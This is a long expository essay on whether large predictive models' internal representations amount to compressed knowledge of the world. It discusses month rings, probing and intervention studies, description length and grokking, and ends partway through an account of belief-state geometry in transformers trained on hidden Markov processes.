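# Can the internal structure of large predictive models be read as compressed knowledge of the world, and how could this be tested?

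## The claim and the terms it needs

Engineers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text. They feed a neural network a vast amount of writing and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts well what comes next. Other predictive models do the same with images, DNA or simulated physical systems. Nobody enters facts about the world by hand, yet when researchers examine the numbers a trained network computes while making a prediction, they often find arrangements that resemble something outside the network, such as the months of the year in a ring. Many of them infer that training has compressed knowledge of the world into the network and that people can read it back out. This inference combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

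Language models predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text "Four months from January is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, the model receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the token that followed, here "May". This penalty, called the prediction loss, can also be expressed in bits, which links prediction to compression.

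### The argument in steps

The case for treating a model's internals as knowledge of the world goes like this:

1. Data come from a structured world. Months follow one another in a fixed order and start again after December, and what people write about birthdays, harvests and tax deadlines carries traces of that order.
2. A model that captures the structure predicts better, so training favours it.
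3. A model has a finite number of parameters. It cannot store everything it sees case by case, so it has to compress regularities into something it can use again.
4. Its internal geometry, meaning the way its computed numbers for related inputs lie relative to one another, therefore comes to mirror the world.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the second step its best-known wording in March 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict human text might never surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He agreed that this is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics requires understanding what about the world creates them, which for human writing includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

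Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote the remark and call this type of intuition "natural, but not formal". They contrast it with the view of language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by likelihood without grasping what the words are about. The remark alone cannot settle which view is right, because it leaves "understand" undefined and does not specify how well a model must predict. A model may predict fairly well from shallow habits of wording. Sutskever has since become more guarded about what the models achieve. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He did not withdraw the earlier claim, but there is some tension between the two, because a model that had grasped the reality behind its text ought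 to cope rather well with cases the text did not cover.

All four steps appear in Goodfire's May 2026 essay *The World Inside Neural Networks*. The essay argues that all data come from a heavily structured reality, and that modelling masses of such data with a large but finite set of parameters forces networks to develop an internal geometry that reproduces the structure of the world. One of its examples is the months of the year. January is close to February and December and far from June and July, and nearby months appear in similar contexts in text. A model optimised to capture such regularities efficiently therefore ends up representing the months in a cycle.

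Goodfire has a financial stake in this claim being right. It describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, to understand, learn from and design AI systems. In February 2026 it announced, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If people could read little in the internals of models, the company would have little to sell. This is a reason to look for independent checks, but not to dismiss the company's experiments, some of which complicate its own account, as shown later.

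The move to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Steps 1 to 3 concern what is useful for a model to capture, not the form in which the model represents it. Shai and colleagues cite a small network with hand-chosen weights that predicts an artificial sequence perfectly, although the geometry their theory leads them to look for is not there in linear form. Good prediction therefore does not by itself require a neat internal geometry, and finding one in a trained network is an empirical result about training.

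Step 3 is also less strict than it sounds. There are 144 ways to add between one and twelve months to a month, and a network with eight billion parameters could memorise every answer using very little of its capacity. The pressure to compress acts on the training data as a whole and does not necessarily affect any particular part of it.

The word "world" is also ambiguous. A language model's only source on the calendar is text, and the calendar is itself a human convention. A ring of months matches the year and the way people write about it equally well. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) uses the phrase "the conceptual structure of the world", which covers both. The months are therefore useful for explaining the thesis, but they are a poor test of it.

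### Points, rings and curves

A network computes in successive stages called layers. When a language model processes the word "August", each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, with thousands of numbers per list in a large model. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, "August" becomes a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The surrounding sentence changes the numbers, so the same word in different sentences produces a cloud of points. The other eleven months have their own clouds. Representation geometry is the arrangement of all these points, including which lie close together, in what direction one lies from another, and whether they form a line or a loop.

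Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the months in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in Mistral 7B, and confirmed circular month representations in Llama 3 8B. The circle is visible only from certain angles, so a plot of a perfect ring shows a view that someone chose. In GPT-2, the activations vary most along a direction related to intensity, and the ring usually appears in the second and third directions of greatest variation, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

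To get beyond pictures, researchers fit a probe, a simple function that reads a chosen quantity off the activations while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe uses only weighted sums. For the months, Engels and colleagues numbered them from 1 to 12 and gave month α the target point

(cos(2πα/12), sin(2πα/12)).

The formula puts January at 30 degrees on a circle, April at 120 and December at 360, next to January. The researchers first reduced the activations to the five directions in which they vary most, then found the weighted sums of those five numbers that come closest, in squared error, to the targets. If the fitted sums also land near the correct angle for sentences not used in the fitting, the month can be read from the activations. However, the researchers chose the circle in the formula, and only the numbers fitted to it came from the network.

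A manifold is a smooth curve or surface on which the activations for one concept lie. In an example from Goodfire's essay, the company trained a small network on images of a car in a valley to predict the next image after a push to the left or right. The activations for the car's positions form a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved it in a straight line through the empty space, the image became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else.

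Every point on that string represents a place in the valley where the car could be. What the points between two calendar terms represent is less obvious. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, where the activations for the seven days sit in a circle. If the stretch from Wednesday to Thursday represented the passing hours, pushing an activation along it should change the hour the model predicts for, say, a train's departure. A push halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal size off the circle, in a direction associated with "early" and "late", changed it by between one and two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states and that the curve joining them is the researchers' interpolation. They also acknowledge that this may be especially likely for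 days of the week, because they are a discrete set.

A state is the set of facts about a system that determines how it can continue. The car's state is its position and momentum, and the calendar's is the current month. A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules by which they change. Twelve points in a ring could represent the calendar's states, but the ring doesn't contain the rule for moving six months forward from August to February, so it is at most part of a world model.

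### Four claims about internal structure

Someone who says that a model "knows" the calendar may mean as little as this: the month can be read off its activations. Such structure is *decodable*. The evidence is a probe that works on fresh inputs, with controls to show that it would not have done as well on meaningless targets. GPT-2 passes on the months. It also answers only 10 of the 144 month sums correctly in Engels and colleagues' tests, when picking months at random would yield about 12. The ring is there and GPT-2 cannot do calendar arithmetic with it. (It may still help the model with something else, such as guessing which month a news report will name next.)

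Structure is *used* if the model's output depends on it. Reading activations can't establish this without an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which get 125 and 143 of the 144 sums right. They overwrote the ring position of one month with that of another and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as strongly as swapping in the whole layer's activations from a prompt about the other month, so these models do use the ring.

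*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models Engels and colleagues edited, works out the month six after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not get the answer by turning halfway round the ring of months. The two inputs come together at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but no ring for the answer is reliably detectable there until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions unaided. When they transplanted activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected total in over 60 per cent of cases, counting the few answers that were exactly 100 too high. Together, the two studies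 suggest that the ring records which month the question named, while the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

A model can use a structure without meeting the *compact* claim, which is that one short model serves many tasks. Suppose a model located August on the ring and then looked up "August, six" in a stored table. Editing the ring would change the answer, so the ring would count as used. But the model would need 144 entries for the months, 49 for the weekdays and 576 for the hours of the day. A short model would instead contain one procedure for adding and three cycle lengths.

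The evidence for compactness is reuse, meaning that different tasks rely on the same parts, so damaging those parts harms all of those tasks. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the main processing block of layer 18, that are used in sums over months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that block cut it only to 86 per cent. Goodfire's plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, explains this sharing with step 3 of the argument, that training favours reuse because the number of parameters is finite.

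This evidence is good but has gaps. To steer the answers by editing the number representations, the researchers had to amplify them to many times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete". How the model gets from 14 back to February remains unexplained, and the model often goes wrong at this step. When it gave wrong answers to questions such as "twenty months after October", transplanting the activations into a sum showed in 63 per cent of trials that it had the correct total, which is 30 in this example. Nobody has measured how short the whole procedure is. The part with the strongest case for being compact is an adding mechanism that contains no information about calendars, whereas the ring that first drew attention is specific to months.

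The last claim is that the structure is *informative*, meaning that people can learn something new and true from it. The months example doesn't support this claim, because anyone who can read a calendar already knows that February comes six months after August. What Feucht and colleagues discovered was a fact about Llama. To support the claim, a finding has to be confirmed by measurements the model had no part in producing. Goodfire's essay reports a candidate, a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease that appeared as a clean curve inside a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work). Establishing whether those biomarkers are real requires independent evidence from patients. Each of the four claims is more ambitious than the one before, but a later claim doesn't always depend on the earlier ones, because a pattern that a model contains but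 never uses could still point a biologist to something true.

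## What good prediction implies about compression

The prediction loss that training reduces also gives the number of bits a computer would need to store the same text with the model's help. Because this is a mathematical fact, the claim that language models compress text is better supported than most claims about their internals. It is less clear how much this implies about the structure inside a network.

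### From probabilities to bits

The probability a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on an event of probability p, so likely events get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. An event with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs three. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the code length of the text is

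L(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives "May" a probability of 0.9 after "Four months from January is", storing that word takes 0.15 bits. A model that assigned all twelve months equal probability would need 3.6 bits. The prediction loss is the average number of bits per word over the training text, so any change to the network that lowers the loss also shortens the code for that text.

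A computer cannot store 0.15 of a bit, so arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, stores the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string AIXI, using a three-letter alphabet. In its toy model, the first letter is A with probability 0.45, I with 0.3 and X with 0.25, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45, I gets 0.45 to 0.75, and X gets the rest. Since the first letter is A, the coder keeps 0 to 0.45 and divides it using the probabilities for the next letter, which are now 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second letter, I, therefore gets 0.09 to 0.36. After all four letters, the interval is 0.322 to 0.341, and the coder stores a short binary fraction that falls inside it, here with the digits 0101010. Anyone with the same model can recover the text by checking which letter's interval contains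 the number at each step, starting with A because the number is below 0.45.

The width of the final stretch is the probability of the whole string, about 0.019, so the ideal code length is −log₂ 0.019, or about 5.7 bits. The seven bits used here are close to that, while an ordinary text file would need 32 bits for the four letters. With exact arithmetic, the overhead stays below two bits however long the text is. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) concludes that compression with a language model therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text.

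Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor if we treat a continuation as likely when it adds few bits to the file. Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip, a common file compressor that looks for repeated strings. It shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3 per cent of its size, but the text it generates is a jumble of letters. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind presented in 2022, shrinks the same data to 8.3 per cent and can continue an article on the House of Lords in coherent English. Gzip thus removes about two thirds of the file's size without representing what the text means. If compression forces a model to represent the world, the need to do so must come from compressing what remains after such simple regularities are removed.

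### A text model that compresses images

Delétang and colleagues also used Chinchilla to compress images and audio, which its training on text had hardly covered, if at all. They cut ImageNet photographs into small greyscale patches and LibriSpeech audiobook recordings into pieces of about 64 milliseconds, then converted the bytes into text characters. According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, an image format, reached 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, an audio format, 30.3 per cent. The paper's detailed results give 48.0 and 21.0 per cent for Chinchilla, a smaller lead over PNG and FLAC.

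The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its current input without changing its parameters. In a test with a smaller Chinchilla model, compression improved quickly as the model received more of the data. We would expect this if the model was learning from the input that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which requires no knowledge of the objects in the photographs.

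These figures leave out the model, Chinchilla, which the recipient needs to unpack the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data included only one gigabyte of each kind. With the model counted, the compressed images take up 14,048.0 per cent of their raw size and the speech 14,021.0 per cent.

A much smaller model does better when its own size is counted as part of the compressed output. Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) with only 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text. On this count, it shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.7 per cent of its original size, but it more than doubled the size of the images. For every dataset, there is a point beyond which extra parameters add more bits to the model than they save in the compressed data, and this point rises as the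 dataset grows.

### Charging for the model

The size of the model plus the size of the data compressed with its help is the description length:

L(model) + L(data given model)

The minimum description length principle, which goes back to 1978 work by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, recommends the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. A table of addition modulo 97 shows how much space a short rule can save. To add modulo 97, one adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 answers, each with 97 possible values, so each answer takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits. Listed in a fixed order, the answers take about 62,100 bits, just under eight kilobytes. One line of Python, `[(a+b)%97 for a in range(97) for b in range(97)]`, produces the same list from 48 characters, or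 384 bits.

| Way to describe the answers | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every answer | about 0 | 62,100 | 62,100 |
| Store half the table, guess the rest | 31,050 | 31,050 | 62,100 |
| Store the whole table | 62,100 | 0 | 62,100 |
| Use the rule | 384 | 0 | 384 |

Storing the answers in the model only moves bits from the description of the answers to the description of the model. Only the rule reduces the total. The line of code needs Python to run, but that adds the same fixed number of bits for every dataset. Prediction loss counts only the bits needed to describe the answers given the model, so it is zero for both the stored table and the rule.

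Andrei Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The structure function that bears his name shows how the rest of the description shrinks as the model grows. For data x and a budget of α bits for the model, it is

h(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

Here S is a set of possible data that includes x, K(S) is the length of the shortest program that describes S, and log₂ |S| is the number of bits needed to identify x within S. For the addition table, h starts near 62,100 and drops to zero once the budget reaches a few hundred bits, which is enough to describe the rule. For a table of random answers, h falls by only one bit for each bit added to the budget, until the budget reaches 62,100 bits.

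Text presumably lies somewhere between these extremes. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan et al., 2025) uses the structure function to describe how language models learn common syntactic patterns first, then increasingly rare facts as models and datasets grow. A grammar rule resembles the addition rule because it is short and widely useful, while a stranger's date of birth is more like an entry in the random table.

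No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers work with upper limits. Simply counting the bits in a network's parameters gives a poor one, because a large network has far more parameters than it needs for what it has learned. Prequential coding, which the statistician Philip Dawid developed in 1984, avoids storing the parameters altogether. In the procedure that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, the sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first answer y₁ with that network's prediction, and both sides then train on it. The updated network encodes the second answer, and so on. At the end the receiver has all the data and an identical trained network, at a total cost of

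L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the question and pᵢ is the prediction of the network trained on the first i − 1 answers.

The length of this code includes the information the network learns along the way, so it distinguishes a network that memorises the table from one that learns the rule. A network that only memorises cannot predict entries it has not seen, so each of the 9,409 entries takes 6.6 bits, or 62,100 in all. A network that works out the rule after 3,000 entries needs about 19,800 bits for those entries and none for the rest. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the method to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compressed the digit labels to 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of their original size, with a network that reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on new images.

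Researchers estimate the model's share of the total by subtracting the bits the finished network would need to encode the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area under the loss curve above its final level. The estimate for the network that learned the addition rule would be 19,800 bits, about fifty times the length of the Python line, because it includes all the bits needed to encode the examples before the network learned the rule.

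*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) strengthens the case for the method by proving that a closely related quantity, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. This length is relative to the range of parameters the training procedure tends to produce, so a network can have a short description because training often produces similar networks, whether or not a person would find it simple.

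### What pushes a network towards the rule

A network without room to store the table could be forced to find the addition rule. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformers can store by training them on random sequences. These contain nothing to generalise, so the networks could learn to predict the training data only by memorising it. As the dataset grew, the amount a network memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Estimates vary with the method and the type of data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 for its own transformers.

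The addition table fits into about 17,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 80,000 at 0.78 bits. The smallest network whose capacity Morris and colleagues list had 80,400 parameters and held 339,000 bits, enough for five such tables. If the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model with eight billion parameters, that model can hold more than 400,000 tables.

A large language model has far too little capacity to memorise all its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with eight billion parameters, trained on about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments on real text, smaller models memorised until their capacity was full, then began to replace details of individual samples with reusable patterns. Lack of space therefore forces a large language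 model to generalise about much of its data, but it would still have room to memorise one small table.

Networks can learn general rules even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network, trained on addition modulo 113, soon answered every training example correctly, while its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. Much later, that accuracy also rose sharply, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. The network had memorised every training example before it generalised, so lack of capacity did not force it to learn the rule.

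Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it adds by rotation, a method that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also explains. The network turns the number a into a rotation by the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. A turn by wa followed by a turn by wb is a turn by w(a + b), and because a sum of 113 brings the rotation back to its starting point, the remainder takes care of itself. The network can combine the two turns with trigonometric identities such as

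cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The researchers then tracked this mechanism through training. They calculated the loss with every rotation frequency removed except the few that the finished network relies on, and again with only those few removed. Both measures changed steadily before the jump in accuracy. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the three phases they found as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The network develops the rule while it still relies on memorised answers, then loses those answers during cleanup.

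The likely cause is weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters during training. Varma and colleagues (2023) propose that memorising and generalising mechanisms compete, and that the penalty favours whichever achieves the same confidence with smaller parameters. Memorising requires larger parameters as examples are added, while the general rule does not. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account correctly predicted two effects. A network that has learned the rule can lose it if training continues on too small a dataset ("ungrokking"), and a network generalises late and only in part when the dataset is near the size at which both mechanisms need equally large parameters ("semi-grokking"). The same review reports that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by changing the initial size of the parameters.

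An inductive bias thus favours the rule here, meaning that the learner tends to settle on one kind of function when the data fit several. This bias depends on the penalty, the amount of data and the starting point. It favours small parameters, which is different from favouring short programs. The two preferences agree in modular addition but may not in harder subjects.

### Training as lossy compression

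The code lengths discussed so far are for recording data exactly. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much information about the input is lost in a model's activations. They compare training to MP3 compression, which saves space by dropping frequencies people cannot hear. On their account, a language model keeps the information that helps to predict the rest of the text and discards everything else.

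Their framework is the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Z the activations and Y the text that follows. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the amount one can tell about the input from the activations, and I(Y;Z) is the amount one can tell about what follows. The best compression minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much predictive information is worth relative to space. Since the activations get all their information about Y through X, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues treat equality as the bound and measure how optimal a model's compression is by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which approaches 1 as the model approaches the bound.

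To estimate these quantities, they place 100 random points on a high-dimensional sphere and measure how closely the direction of each activation matches each point. They calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution and average it over all layers. They then repeat the calculation for groups of tokens that share the same neighbouring text, one to four tokens wide, and measure how far the entropy falls. They use 10,000 text samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

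OLMo2, an open family of language models, includes intermediate versions saved during training. Its 7-billion-parameter model first gains information about the following text. Then, as the loss flattens, it loses information about the input and moves towards the bound. The 32-billion model does much the same, but the 1-billion model slowly moves away from the bound after the first phase. Across 47 models from six families, the ratio correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), whereas I(Y;Z) alone showed no significant correlation. The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions.

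"Optimal" may overstate this result, because the straight line is generally looser than the true bound, which Conklin and colleagues could compute only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They could also take only very short stretches of neighbouring text into account. At a width of four tokens, the estimates become so noisy that some models appear to cross the bound, which is impossible. They cite earlier work on simpler networks in which the compression phase depended on the type of non-linearity, and in which networks generalised without compressing. Their own correlation does not establish that compression causes the better scores.

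*I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a companion essay by Conklin, links compression to geometry. Conklin argues that lossy compression pushes functionally similar things together by discarding detail that has no bearing on the goal, and that a good compression mirrors the similarities in its source. The theory supports only part of this. The ideal compression merges inputs that call for the same predictions, but mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one rearrangement of the activations. If the months sat on their ring in alphabetical order, the activations would carry exactly as much information about the input and about what follows. (The study's estimate blurs neighbouring points and may pick up some of the order.) The calendar order that researchers find in real models therefore needs a further explanation.

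### Structure for a learner with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity places no limit on how long a program may run, but a real network can only do so much computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into description length. Among all programs P that run within a time T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

that is, the length of the program plus the expected number of bits for the data X. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data. The bits that remain are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to a learner with that much computing time. The addition table has an epiplexity of at most a few hundred bits, because the rule is both short and fast.

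Finzi and colleagues illustrate the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern that the models learn quickly, so entropy and epiplexity are both low. Rule 30 produces results that look random, and the loss hardly falls, so entropy is high and there is almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss keeps falling slowly, and epiplexity is high.

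In a further experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose as the researchers allowed more computation, then dropped abruptly when a model that writes out the intermediate steps became the better choice. A network with enough computation to work through the steps one at a time needs only the rule, while one that has to jump straight to the result must learn which shapes travel across the row and what happens when they collide, which takes far more bits to describe. Finzi and colleagues take the drop to mean that the step-by-step model has "likely" found the simple solution. If they are right, the best predictor available to a limited learner may contain real regularities of a system without containing the law that governs it.

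A predictor may also have to work out things that the source of the data never did. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the culprit first and write the clues afterwards, but a model that is to predict the name has to infer it from the clues. They built a simple version of this from random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. They showed the models some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The final loss matched that of a predictor that uses the visible probabilities and estimates the hidden ones from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data did no estimating. (The theory of belief states says exactly what such a predictor has to keep track of.)

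A lower loss does not always mean that a model has learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and models trained that way ended with a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, these models judged which side had the advantage significantly more accurately than the others did, and solved chess puzzles about equally well.

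These numbers are rough. The easier method estimates epiplexity from the area under the loss curve, which Finzi and colleagues call "not rigorous". A stricter method trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates, and measures the gap between their predictions at each step. Its estimates are typically several times smaller, though both methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order. By the stricter method, web text contained more structure than chess games, and small images contained the least, with over 99 per cent of their information random. Epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so it cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rules of chess from one that has learned an equally long list of opening moves.

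### From code length to internal structure

A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it. If the model's average loss on a text of n tokens is ℓ bits per token, arithmetic coding can store the text in fewer than nℓ + 2 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the model. This holds for any predictor, because the length of the encoded text depends only on the probabilities the predictor assigns, not on how it computes them. Two networks with identical outputs therefore compress the text equally well, even if one contains a table and the other a rule.

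Counting the model's size gives only limited evidence about its internal structure. In prequential coding, the short description of a network is a recipe for training it: the code, the starting point and the compressed data. This recipe can be short even if no part of the trained network is simple or resembles the world. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* states in a footnote that the information a model absorbs, as the paper defines it, is predictive compression and "not semantic or representation-level information". Of the four claims about internal structure, compression therefore supports at most compactness, and only for the network as a whole. Determining whether a particular ring or map is decodable or used still requires studying the activations.

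Even networks that have found the same short rule can carry it out in different ways. Transformers trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in circles and then use one of two algorithms, which *Clustering and Alignment* calls "Clock" and "Pizza". Clock resembles the way people read a clock, while Pizza is unfamiliar. Either can produce a low loss, so we can't identify a network's algorithm from its low loss alone.

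## What an ideal predictor must keep track of

A network with low prediction loss can ignore only some differences between past inputs. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes which differences an ideal predictor must track. It treats the data as the output of a hidden Markov model, a machine that has fixed probabilities for which token it emits at each step and which hidden state it moves to next. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given the tokens so far.

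A predictor that does as well as possible has to distinguish all pasts that lead to different probabilities for the entire future, a general result that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001. To see why, suppose a predictor carries only an internal state from one token to the next, as a recurrent neural network does, and two pasts leave it in the same state although they make different futures likely. At some point in a shared continuation, the correct forecasts for the next token will differ, but the predictor will give the same forecast in both cases and will be wrong in at least one.

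Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the row of numbers η is the old belief, the new one is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The observer multiplies the old belief by the token's matrix and then divides by the sum of the result, which is the probability of seeing x, so that the new belief again adds up to one. This is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time.

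### The update by hand

Shai and colleagues, whose 2024 paper applied this theory to transformers, explain it with the Zero-One-Random process, which endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. State S0 always emits 0 and leads to S1. State S1 always emits 1 and leads to SR, which emits either bit with probability ½ and leads back to S0. With the states in this order and semicolons between the rows, the matrices are

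T⁽⁰⁾ = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; ½ 0 0]

T⁽¹⁾ = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; ½ 0 0]

An observer who joins at a random moment starts with the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is 0, multiplying by T⁽⁰⁾ gives (⅙, ⅓, 0), and dividing by the sum, ½, gives the new belief (⅓, ⅔, 0). S1 is twice as likely as S0 because the state before S1 always emits a 0, while the state before S0 does so only half the time. If the next token is 1, multiplying by T⁽¹⁾ gives (0, 0, ⅔), which normalizes to (0, 0, 1), so the observer is certain that a random bit comes next.

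| Tokens seen | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The machine has three states, but the observer needs seven beliefs, because prediction also involves working out where in the cycle the machine is. The histories 10 and 01 give the same forecast for the next token but lead to different beliefs. If a 0 follows 01, it must be the random bit, so the next token is certain to be 0. If a 0 follows 10, it must have come from S0, so the next token is certain to be 1. A predictor that remembered only its last forecast could not tell the two histories apart, so it could not get both of these predictions right.

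With three states, we can draw every belief as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal belief in all three. Shai and colleagues call the arrangement of these points the belief state geometry, and proposed that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would contain it.

### A fractal in the activations

The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states in which an observer never becomes certain of the current state. At each step, the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. If the observer starts out considering the states equally likely, seeing an A changes their probabilities to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first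 number to 0.97, while a B instead gives roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Each letter shrinks the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the next letter does the same to the copies. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. Shai and colleagues derived this shape from the theory. It is a demanding prediction because nothing about the shape is obvious from the three-state machine or the strings of letters it produces.

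They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences of ten tokens. They then recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer keeps at each token position and to which every layer adds its output. They paired the final activations for every possible input with the belief from the update rule, then fitted a linear probe to these pairs. The probe's map from 64 dimensions to the plane of the triangle reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

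A linear map that combines 64 numbers might reproduce the fractal by chance. To test this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but removed its connection with the text. The best map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and applied it to the other 80 per cent, where the error was similar to that of the full fit. The fractal appeared gradually during training, as the prediction loss fell.

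These controls don't rule out the simpler explanation that the network tracks nothing beyond the next letter. The last layer could still show the fractal, because it has to produce the next letter's probabilities, and in Mess3 those determine the belief completely. The probability of an A, for instance, is 0.7725 times the belief in the first state plus 0.11375 times the combined belief in the other two.

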